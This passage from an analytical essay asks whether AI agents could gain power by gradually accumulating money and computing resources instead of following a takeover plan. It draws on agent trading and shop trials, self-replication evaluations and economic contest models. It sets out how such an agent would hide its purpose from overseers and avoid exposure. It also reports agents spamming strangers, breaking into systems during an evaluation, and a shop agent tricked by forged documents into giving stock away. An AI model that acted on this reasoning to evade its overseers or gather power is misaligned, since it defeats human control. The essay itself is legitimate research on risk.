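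The failures in the two trials were of several kinds.

| Failure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Lack of customers | GPT-5.6 Sol offered to repair web pages, wrote to 20 prospects and heard nothing back |
| Bad judgement | Paying testers to buy the app, billing strangers, changing the price six times |
| Long idle periods | Most agents chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, and Muse slept for more than 40 hours without a break |
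| Faulty equipment | A frozen computer, a bank card without a usable security code |
| Blocks by other people or their systems | Bot checks, email limits, runs that the experimenters stopped |

Only the blocks are failures against an opponent. A stranger who deletes an email isn't responding to the sender's strategy, and nobody made Muse sleep. Some of the blocks also followed from bad judgement. Grok gave job seekers a reason to resist when it collected their addresses and offered to rewrite their CVs. Several told it to stop, and one started a public discussion to ask who else was getting the messages.

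These trials support neither side strongly. Agents that can't attract a customer haven't reached the stage at which rivals would start to undercut them. The trials were also short, and Bottleneck Labs did not report how people would have done with the same $300 and three days. Many human founders would also have sold nothing.

### A shop whose customers push back

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where it had no trouble finding customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month in 2025 and used Claude Sonnet 3.7. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office messaging system. Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge and played the part of the wholesalers.

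The customers were Anthropic employees, and many of them enjoyed testing the agent. They talked it into handing out discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away goods, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When someone pointed out that a 25 per cent staff discount made little sense in a shop where almost every customer was on the staff, the agent agreed and said it would drop the codes. Within days it was offering them again. Discounts that large can wipe out a shop's profit. A drink that costs the shop $2.00 and normally sells for $2.50 loses 12.5 cents when sold at 25 per cent off.

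The agent also lost money in ways unrelated to bargaining. The steepest fall in the shop's value came after it bought a large number of metal cubes and priced them below cost. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

The second phase went much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an account of the later months, reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the shop opened branches in New York and London. Several things had changed:

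- Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, ran the shop.
- The agent could always see what it had paid for each item, keep records about customers, and collect payment before it ordered anything.
- Its instructions made it research the price and delivery time of a new product before it gave a quote.
- Another agent acted as chief executive, set targets and ruled on requests for special treatment.

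Anthropic considers the compulsory research one of the most effective changes, but is less enthusiastic about the chief executive agent. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after the chief executive arrived, but it approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Both agents ran on the same model, so the chief executive tended to have the same weaknesses as the shopkeeper. An agent that delegates to a copy of itself to make up for its poor judgement of people may have the same problem.

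Most of the useful changes reduced how much the agent had to understand its customers. A shopkeeper who knows what an item cost, and won't sell it for less, doesn't have to work out whether a customer is bluffing. Like the simple bidding rule in Texas, this suggests that a good procedure can replace a fair amount of strategic skill. We can't easily tell how much of the improvement came from procedures, though, because the models also changed and the staff were getting tired of asking for discounts.

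Some of them then tried less familiar tricks. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions months later at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price. One employee persuaded the shopkeeper that a staff member called Mihir had been elected its chief executive, and the project's supervisors had to step in.

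The shop faced a harder test at the *Wall Street Journal*, where Anthropic installed it for three weeks and nearly 70 journalists could message it. According to the columnist Joanna Stern, whose article To Vima republished, one journalist accused the older version of breaking a company rule, which he had made up, about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. When he demanded that the agent stop charging for goods, it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish to give away, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red. The newer version, which had a second agent as chief executive, refused such requests for a while. Then a reporter produced a false company document and the minutes of a fictitious board meeting, which suspended the chief executive's powers and all sales for profit. Both agents accepted them, and everything was free again.

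Of all the trials with real money, this is the clearest support for the objection. The newer agent could run a profitable shop when most customers meant well, but it gave the stock away when someone studied how it made decisions and tailored lies to exploit them. Its procedures protected it only until somebody persuaded it to set them aside. If the till had been unable to sell below cost, the forged minutes would not have worked, but the agent also could not have taken the occasional worthwhile loss, such as clearing out food about to spoil.

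The journalists had unusual freedom because Anthropic had invited them to break the system and nobody would punish them for forging a document. An ordinary customer has more reason to fear punishment and would gain only a snack. But an agent that held millions of dollars would attract people willing to take bigger risks.

### Live trading contests

An agent that trades on an exchange doesn't have to find or chat with customers, since somebody is nearly always willing to buy or sell at some price. The best-known live contest between models is Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 runs. In its first season, in autumn 2025, six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency contracts for 17 days. Two made a profit. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances of $12,231 for Qwen3 Max and $10,489 for DeepSeek. The other four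 each lost more than 30 per cent, though published figures for them differ.

In the next season, eight models traded US technology stocks for two weeks under four sets of rules. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of their money. Grok 4.20 got the best result, under rules that let each model see how its rivals were doing. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) points out that nobody can tell whether Grok traded differently because of what it saw. Grok made 158 trades under those rules and Qwen made 1,418, although Qwen had won the first season with only 43.

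Results elsewhere are about as erratic. The University of Hong Kong ran a live trial in currency markets in which Qwen gained 9.9 per cent and DeepSeek lost 15.1 per cent. According to ThinkAdvisor, the blog Flat Circle followed 11 such contests and found that at least one model made money in each, but the median model made money in only two. When several models make risky bets, at least one will probably come out ahead.

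Prediction markets are a purer test of whether an agent knows better than other people. A contract might cost 60 cents today and pay $1 if it rains in Chicago tomorrow. It is worth buying only if the chance of rain is above 60 per cent, and the price already reflects what everyone else thinks. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to bet on the exchange Kalshi for 57 days. All six lost between 16.0 and 30.8 per cent. The same models lost only 1.1 per cent on average over a shorter period on another exchange, Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange for bets instead of choosing from a fixed list as they did on Kalshi.

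The largest trial involved ordinary people's money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,505 accounts whose owners had paid for an AI agent to trade small, volatile cryptocurrencies for 21 days. About 16 per cent of the accounts finished with a profit. One obstacle was the fee of 2.3 per cent on each trade, which meant that an agent lost about 4.5 per cent if it bought a coin and sold it at the same price.

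Barton and colleagues also followed a later group of agents, most of which traded pretend money at real prices. These agents made a profit on 41 per cent of their completed trades, compared with 50 per cent for human amateurs on the same exchange. Simple rules could have prevented many of their mistakes. They borrowed as heavily in volatile markets as in calm ones. About 43 per cent of their positions were up by at least 3 per cent at some point in the first day, but the agents closed nearly half of those at a loss. They seem to have lost more through carelessness than through being outwitted.

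There is some evidence on the other side. Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, found that agents in live markets often did better than buying and holding, although results varied widely. Skill is hard to tell from luck in such results. If an agent beats the market by 5 percentage points a year on average, but its result in a typical year is 10 points above or below that average, a single year's result can't reliably show whether it is skilled.

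1. After T years, chance still moves the agent's average result by about 10/√T points.
2. To be reasonably sure that the edge is real, we would want it to be at least twice that size, so 5 must be at least 20/√T.
3. This requires a T of at least 16 years.

A contest of 17 days, or even 57, is long enough to identify an agent that loses money very fast, but too short to establish that a winner has an edge.

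One way around this is to replay history many times. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had six models trade large US stocks in simulations of 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. Two runs of the same model ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in the 2026 simulation differed by only 8.7. None of the 91 runs showed a statistically significant gain beyond what the general kinds of stock it held would explain. The agents did no better with the news than without it, and a simple rule that followed price trends made more money than any of them. Wang mostly tested small and medium-sized models, so the best current ones may do better. But no live contest has yet shown a model beating a simple benchmark for long enough to rule out luck.

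Successful trading agents could exist without appearing in this evidence. According to ThinkAdvisor, a former hedge-fund data scientist wrote on his blog that people who find a working trading method have every reason to keep quiet about it.

An agent can also earn money from the markets without beating anybody. A fund that tracks 500 large US companies returned 12.1 per cent from January to 11 November 2026, and anyone with a brokerage account could have bought it. But this method is slow, and other investors get richer at the same rate. At 7 per cent a year, $10,000 would take about two centuries to become $10 billion.

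### Identity checks, payment checks and quotas

An agent with money still can't buy computing power if the provider won't accept it as a customer. Banks and cloud companies usually want to know who a customer is, whether the payment is good and how much the customer intends to use. Each of these checks can be a fixed obstacle for one applicant, while for another the company adjusts the check in response to the applicant's attempts to pass it.

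| Check | As a fixed test | As an adaptive opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A program compares everyone's documents with the same list of requirements | Staff look into an odd application, or the company changes its requirements after a fraud |
| Payment | The payment goes through if the details match and the account holds enough | A fraud team notices an unusual pattern and freezes the account |
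| Quota | Every new customer has the same limit | An employee decides whether to raise the limit, based on how the customer has behaved |

The difference between a fixed check and one that adapts matters most after a failure. Suppose an applicant has a 60 per cent chance of passing on the first attempt. If the check is fixed and allows repeated, independent attempts, the chance of passing within three tries is 94 per cent. If the first failure prompts someone to look more closely, the second attempt may be almost hopeless, and the applicant may lose accounts it already had. Patience is enough to pass the fixed check, but an agent that could be investigated has to consider how its first attempt will look to someone reviewing it later.

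The more a customer tries to buy, the more likely the seller's checks are to be adaptive. A company can't afford to have a person study every customer who spends $20 a month, so small customers mostly deal with software, but it can easily afford to study one who wants thousands of its most expensive chips. Checks also get stricter in response to bad behaviour, as they did with Qwen. The first email provider's limit was a fixed rule, and Qwen got around it by spending a little money. The second provider blocked the account. By the time the invoices went out, people were complaining and Bottleneck Labs was looking at what its agent had done.

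The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested whether models can do simplified versions of the tasks a system would need to complete to copy itself across the internet without permission, such as passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing power. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 such tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Models were best at the early stages, getting money and computing power, and weaker at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. Models have improved a great deal since then, so today's would probably score higher.

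Gathering resources turned out to be the easier part, which gives the accumulation strategy some support. But the scores are better evidence that models can handle paperwork and software than that they can handle a suspicious bank. The institute warns that success on these simplified tasks doesn't guarantee success in a real setting, where it thinks models are unlikely to manage the whole process. They would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four steps, its chance of completing all four would be only 13 per cent.

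In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July.

### Resources that people hand over

In most of these trials, the agents didn't have to pass a bank's checks. Bottleneck Labs supplied accounts, cards and computers, Nof1 and the *Prediction Arena* researchers supplied $10,000 at a time, and Anthropic supplied a shop with customers already in the building. Delegation, in which an owner lets an agent use resources that remain the owner's, gives the agent money and access without its having to compete for them.

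Working payment access spares an agent a lot of difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol had $350 and faced no opponent, yet it struggled to pay a testing service $99.50 when parts of its payment setup failed. It could not use its bank card because a fault in the bank's system hid the security code. Its login for the other card had expired, and when it signed in again, it used the wrong email address and found an empty wallet. It then tried to pay directly from the bank account, but Bottleneck Labs had not given it the necessary login.

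People seem willing to delegate to AI agents without much evidence that doing so will make money. The owners in Barton and colleagues' first group deposited 4,984 ether, a cryptocurrency, with agents that had no record of success. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the vending project grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year, although its first shop had lost money. Owners may hand over resources out of curiosity, for convenience or in the hope of future profit, and none of these motives requires the agent to outwit them.

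Software for delegating financial tasks to AI agents is also spreading. The AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new tools increasingly let agents make transfers and trades themselves, whereas earlier ones more often let them only read and analyse data.

Owners can usually take back what they delegate to an agent. Bottleneck Labs stopped two agents while they were working. The cryptocurrency owners withdrew 92 per cent of what they had deposited. Owners also set limits in advance. The agents in *Prediction Arena* could put no more than 15 per cent of an account into any one market, and could not borrow or move money elsewhere. Even in Project Vend's second phase, the shopkeeper agent had to ask a person before buying anything.

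An agent that does what its owner wants may never conflict with these limits. One that wanted to keep the money, or use it for something the owner would refuse, would have to hide its intentions from a person who can read its messages and close its account. The owner would then be a gatekeeper who knows much more about the agent than a bank knows about a new customer. An agent that is given a resource therefore doesn't have to compete to get it, but would still have to contend with its owner to use it freely.

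Owners watch their own accounts, however, and one model can work for thousands of owners. All 3,505 accounts in the first cryptocurrency trial used the same model, and 1,544 of them bought the same coin in one hour. Barton and colleagues don't suggest that the agents planned this together. Each owner could have withdrawn from one account, but only the company that ran the platform could have stopped them all.

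## Whether accumulation demands less than a takeover plan

An agent that trades with $10,000 of someone else's money has already got past one gatekeeper, but it would need far more money to threaten anyone. It could try to accumulate that money through many small wins, whereas a takeover plan depends on a few large steps.

### Ten steps or 1,380 contests

Suppose a takeover plan has ten steps, each step works 90 per cent of the time, and any failure ends the plan. The whole plan then works about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10).

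Another agent enters a series of contests and always stakes 10 per cent of its wealth. It wins 55 per cent of them, gaining as much as it staked, and loses its stake in the rest.

1. A win multiplies its wealth by 1.1, and a loss multiplies it by 0.9.
2. The logarithm of its wealth therefore grows by 0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 per contest on average. This is about 0.005, so its wealth typically grows by about 0.5 per cent per contest.
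3. A thousandfold gain requires the logarithm to grow by ln 1,000, or about 6.9, which takes about 1,380 contests.

By then, about half of such agents would have at least a thousand times their original money, and about 3 per cent would have less than they started with. Reaching that point would take less than five months at ten contests a day, but more than 26 years at one a week.

The agent never has to plan beyond the current contest. Ferguson's *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games* shows that wealth grows fastest in the long run if the agent stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of it, where p is the agent's chance of winning. If p is 55 per cent, the stake is 10 per cent. The agent doesn't need to know what contests will come later or save money for better ones, because the logarithm of its final wealth is a sum with one term for each contest, and each stake affects only its own term.

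This supports the accumulation strategy well, but the support depends on two conditions. The first is that the agent wants steady growth rather than the highest average result. Ferguson imagines a gambler who can bet once a day for 20 days, with a two-thirds chance of winning each bet. Betting everything every day gives the highest average result, 315 times the original sum, but the gambler ends up with nothing 99.97 per cent of the time.

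The other condition is that what the agent stakes now doesn't affect its later chances of winning. This holds for coin flips, but not when a rival sees the agent bidding heavily and changes their own bids. The agent then has to consider what each bid reveals, so it again needs opponent modelling and a longer planning horizon.

The agent also needs to win more often than it loses. If it stakes a tenth of its wealth on each contest and wins only 50 per cent of them, its wealth typically shrinks by about 0.5 per cent per contest. With that stake, its wealth shrinks even if it wins 52 per cent. Its best stake would then be 4 per cent of its wealth, and a thousandfold gain would take about 8,600 contests. Rivals can therefore slow the agent down greatly by winning three more contests in every hundred.

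Kelly (1956) showed in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* that if the odds are fair given what everyone knows, a gambler's money can grow only as fast as the gambler receives extra information about the results. An agent whose money keeps growing through such bets must therefore know something that the odds don't reflect. The growth stops once its rivals know it too, because the odds change to reflect it.

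The agent may not know whether it has an advantage over its rivals. It would need about 400 contests to be reasonably sure that it was winning 55 per cent of the time rather than 50. If its rivals change their behaviour before then, its record will mostly reflect how they used to behave.

The comparison also slightly understates the takeover plan's chance of success. If the agent could retry each failed step once, each step would work 99 per cent of the time and the whole plan 90 per cent. An agent that has become rich still has to carry out a takeover. If its wealth let it skip half of the ten steps, at least one of the remaining five would still fail 41 per cent of the time without retries.

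### How the two strategies compare

| | Takeover plan | Accumulation strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Planning horizon | Until the agent's control is secure | Until the next few deals pay off |
| Opponents | Anyone who would resist, possibly all at once | The rivals, sellers and gatekeepers for each resource, mostly one at a time |
| Secrecy | Necessary from the first step | Necessary if the agent's purpose would alarm somebody |
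| Feedback | Often late, and sometimes only once | Soon after each contest |
| Tolerance of error | One failure may end the plan | The agent can win back money, but perhaps not trust |

The clearest advantage of accumulation over a takeover plan is that it requires less planning ahead. Barak and Edelman's doubts about long-range strategy strengthen this advantage, since planning years ahead may be beyond anyone's ability.

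The comparison of opponents is less favourable to accumulation. An accumulating agent meets more opponents in total, though most have no reason to share information with each other. Opponents also become more capable as the stakes rise. To turn $10,000 into $10 billion at the same rate, the agent would need about 2,760 contests, with stakes rising from $1,000 to about $1 billion. Many people would risk $1,000 against a stranger without asking why the stranger wanted the bet, but anyone risking $1 billion would pay experts to find out. By the end, the agent might face opponents about as capable as those a takeover plan would have to overcome.

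Holding money also keeps an agent's intentions private. In Colonel Blotto, two players divide their forces among several battlefields, and the player who sends more to a battlefield wins it. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) analyses a version in which one player places some forces early, where the opponent can see them. For a fixed total budget, that player does worse the more it places in advance. Similarly, an agent that keeps its money in the bank reveals less than one that has already leased a building or approached an official. The agent gets this benefit by deciding later, without having to predict anybody.

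Quick feedback helps an agent less in dealing with gatekeepers, such as banks, than in competing with rivals. The agent learns within days whether it won a contract, but nobody tells it when a bank has started to review its account.

### Attempts to avoid the contest

An agent that accumulates resources by choosing easy contests still needs some idea of what other people know, though a rough idea may be enough. Suppose it finds that it can buy used servers for $800 and resell them for $1,000. Other dealers may have overlooked the opportunity, or they may know that the servers are faulty. If they overlooked it, they will bid the price up once they notice, until little profit remains and the agent has to find something else. The agent could avoid most competition by taking jobs too small for anyone else to bother with, but at $2 a job it would need five million of them to make $10 million.

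Another reply is that trade isn't a contest because both sides gain, but they still have to divide that gain. If a server is worth $100 to the agent and $60 to its owner, both gain at any price in between, and the price determines how they split the $40. The economist Hirshleifer argued in *The Dark Side of the Force* that potential conflict affects even peaceful exchange, because what people accept depends partly on what would happen if they fought. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) draw a similar conclusion from economic models in which property is costly to protect. Prices in these models depend on the parties' relative power as well as on what they want and own.

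The agent may not need to bargain well, though. If another owner offers an identical server for $70, the agent need not pay more than that, even if it negotiates badly. So the reply works for goods with many sellers, but not for the trust of a particular administrator, or for the newest chips when one company controls the supply.

The agent could also hire people, or other AI systems, to supply the skill. Suppose it wins half its contests alone but 55 per cent with an adviser's help. If it stakes a tenth of its wealth at even odds each time, its expected gain with the adviser is 1 per cent of its wealth per contest. Its typical growth is only about half that, because wins and losses compound, so an adviser who charged half the expected gain would take all of it. If the agent can't grow its wealth without an adviser, a good one has no reason to charge less unless other advisers are competing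 for the job.

The agent would also have to recognise a good adviser. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, people with weaker agents got worse terms but didn't seem to notice. An agent could compare advisers' results over many deals, which requires patience more than insight into character. But this works badly for a lawyer or fixer it needs only once. Any adviser who learns what the agent wants could also report it.

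The reply that small losses are recoverable is correct for most market contests. The agent in the earlier calculation loses 45 per cent of its contests and still grows rich. But suppose each contest also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the agent in a way that permanently stops it. The agent would then have only a 25 per cent chance of getting through all 1,380 contests, which is worse than the ten-step plan. If the chance of exposure were one in ten thousand, it would have an 87 per cent chance. Taking many small steps is therefore an advantage only if each step is extremely unlikely to alarm anyone, a condition that might be harder to meet for an agent with a secret purpose than for a student with a lemonade stand.

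### Whether wealth can replace skill

A rich agent might be able to outspend opponents it can't outthink. One formula that Skaperdas and Vaidya use shows how this could work. If sides A and B spend a and b on a contest, A's chance of winning is:

ψaᵐ / (ψaᵐ + (1 − ψ)bᵐ)

Here ψ, between 0 and 1, measures any advantage A has apart from its spending, such as better technology or greater skill, and m measures how strongly the result depends on spending. Suppose ψ is 1/3, so that A would win only a third of the time if both sides spent the same. To get an even chance, A would have to spend twice as much as B if m is 1, and four times as much if m is 1/2.

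Skaperdas and Vaidya also have a version for lawsuits and lobbying, in which the person deciding may be biased. If a judge initially thinks B is nine times as likely as A to be right, and m is 1, A needs nine times as much effort as B for an even chance. A wary administrator is much like that judge, so buying access from one could be very expensive even if they are open to persuasion.

Richer sides don't always win, however. In *The Paradox of Power*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008) describe how poorer contenders often narrow the gap with richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into the fight.

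A simple version of Hirshleifer's model shows why. One side has $200 and the other has $100. Each divides its money between fighting and production, which adds a dollar to a common pool for every dollar spent. Each side's share of the pool equals its share of the total spending on fighting. In equilibrium, both spend $75 on fighting. The richer side produces $125 and the poorer side $25, so the pool is $150 and each takes $75. The poorer side started with half as much money but ends up with the same income. It spends three-quarters of its money on fighting because the richer side produces most of the pool.

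The result changes if fighting is more decisive. Suppose a side that spends 20 per cent more on fighting gets about three times as large a share. The poorer side then spends all $100 on fighting, the richer side spends $120 of its $200, and they take about $20 and $60 of the remaining $80. The richer side, which started with twice as much as the poorer side, ends up with three times as much.

People behave roughly as the model predicts. In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (1998), Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith ran 24 experiments with 279 people and found that participants' choices were much closer to equilibrium than to full cooperation. Choices drifted somewhat toward cooperation, especially when the same partners kept meeting.

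The role of decisiveness is easier to see in a different kind of contest. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which two players each stake some of their wealth, and the winner takes the loser's stake. Suppose the richer player stakes $200 and the poorer player $100.

| A player's chance of winning is in proportion to | Richer player's chance | Richer player's average gain |
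|---|---|---|
| The square root of its stake | 59% | −$24 |
| Its stake | 67% | $0 |
| The square of its stake | 80% | $40 |

In the middle row, the richer player wins twice as often but risks twice as much, so its wealth gives it no advantage on average.

Very large differences in wealth can settle a contest without a fight. In *Accumulation of individual fitness or wealth as a population game* (2017), players who fight and lose also lose wealth, and richer players are more likely to win. When two players know that one is much richer, the poorer one gives way and the richer one takes everything. A very rich agent might then need little skill, because its opponents would predict that they would lose and give way.

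*'Doggedness' or 'disengagement'?* (2015) reports that in experiments with teams, poorer teams fought doggedly when inequality was moderate, but richer teams lost interest when it was high. The kind of conflict also matters. In *The paradox of power revisited*, Cruz and Torrens (2019) model groups that fight each other while their members also fight among themselves. In their model, the paradox holds within groups but not between them.

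An accumulating agent starts out poorer than its rivals, so the paradox initially works in its favour if it is willing to put most of its resources into conflict. Once it is richer, the paradox works against it unless spending is decisive or its lead is already enormous. Wealth is therefore a better substitute for skill near the end of accumulation than in the middle, and the agent needs some other advantage to get through the middle.

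### Overseers and growing opposition

Accumulation demands the least strategic skill in contests such as buying flour at the market price, where nobody cares what the buyer wants it for. But an AI agent usually has an overseer who cares what its purchases are for, so an agent with a forbidden purpose has to hide that purpose even when the purchase itself is easy.

Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent is working for itself. The agent then makes a small, unexplained purchase of computing time, which the overseer considers three times as likely from an agent working for itself as from an honest one. After four such purchases, the overseer should put the chance at 45 per cent. To avoid this, the agent has to know which purchases will look strange, what explanation will satisfy the overseer, and whether that explanation fits its earlier ones. This is opponent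 modelling of the overseer, not of the seller of the computing time, and the agent has to keep doing it for as long as it accumulates resources.

A commenter on the alignment researcher Joe Carlsmith's 2024 post *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* expects capable AI systems to choose plans that both "look benign" and "tilt the playing field further in the AI's favor". An agent would need to judge its overseers well to find such plans.

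An agent that really has put off deciding what to do has no takeover plan for an overseer to discover in its messages or reasoning. But it still has to explain why it wants more than its task requires, and saying that the extra might be useful later would not reassure the overseer.

Other people may also resist more as the agent's holdings grow. *Ruling the Roost* describes an experiment in which groups of six competed for prizes. In one version, winning a prize made a player less likely to win more later, and the top player won only 20 per cent of the prizes, against 13 per cent for the bottom player. The other version allowed patronage, which generally means rewarding supporters. There the top player won almost half of the prizes, and the bottom player won 2 per cent. So growing opposition isn't inevitable. A rich agent might be able to buy allies, but it would then have to judge which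 of them would stay loyal.

Even a slight increase in opposition could greatly slow the growth in the earlier calculation. Suppose the agent's win rate starts at 55 per cent and falls by half a percentage point each time its wealth doubles, and the agent always chooses the best stake. It then needs about 1,190 contests to double its money five times, compared with about 690 if its win rate stays at 55 per cent. To double it ten times, a roughly thousandfold gain, it needs about 21,500 contests, nearly 14,000 of them for the last doubling.

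### Which AI systems the dispute concerns

In a 2024 post, Carlsmith points out that the classic argument for AI takeover relies heavily on systems that could take over very easily and in many ways. A system like that already has all the adversarial strategic skill it needs, so it has little use for a strategy that requires less. A system that loses nearly every contest won't accumulate much. The dispute matters most for systems in between, which can win some contests but would probably fail if they tried to take over now.

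In a 2025 revision of the framework, Carlsmith describes three sets of conditions for an AI to seek power in ways that people did not intend. One set concerns its abilities as an agent. The AI has to make plans, consider plans that involve seeking such power, and stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. Accumulation shortens each plan and lets the agent put off considering a takeover. Some takeover scenarios in the 2024 post begin with systems that merely want somewhat more resources or freedom. But the agent still has to keep saving through hundreds of contests, and many people who can balance a household budget find sustained saving hard.

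The next set of conditions concerns motives. The AI has to care about results in the world that are far enough ahead for it to get power and use it first. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task, which might not have time to hack into extra computers even if they would help. Accumulating resources doesn't make this condition easier to meet. An agent may need little foresight to win each contest, but it has no reason to build a fortune over several years unless it cares about what happens after that.

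The last set concerns incentives, where the accumulation strategy makes the biggest difference. Carlsmith compares an AI's best option for seeking power with its best alternative. The choice depends on how satisfied the AI is with the alternative, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes the means of getting it, how likely it is to succeed, and how much it dislikes failing. An employee considering stealing $10 million from her company, for example, has to think about her present job, life on the run, her objections to theft, and the chance of getting caught. An agent that earns money through ordinary trade can avoid most of the acts it might object to, and it usually loses only what it staked when it fails. It could therefore have good reason to accumulate resources long before it had good reason to attempt a takeover.

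Wealth can also make a takeover less attractive. Suppose an agent values its present situation at 60, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent, so it would reject the ten-step plan. If growing rich raises its chance to 70 per cent, it should go ahead. But if wealth also raises the value of its ordinary situation to 80, it would need a chance above 80 per cent, and it should still not try. A commenter on the 2024 post makes a similar argument. An AI that wanted paperclips could sell its services and buy enormous numbers of them, while a violent takeover would be costly and would give everyone else, including other AI systems, a strong motive to fight back.

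Another commenter replied that people should also worry about peaceful or lawful takeovers. An AI might, for example, persuade people to hand over control, or lobby for permission to do something that harms them. An agent following the accumulation strategy could therefore end up with more influence than anyone intended to give it, even if it never attempts a violent takeover.

For systems in the middle range, the people who control resources can affect several parts of this calculation. Carlsmith uses the term "option control" for shaping what an AI can do, as distinct from what it wants. A bank that investigates unusual transfers makes success less likely and the consequences of failure worse. A cloud company that asks large customers what they are doing may force an agent to choose between lying and going without the service, so asking could be enough to stop an agent that is unwilling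 to lie.
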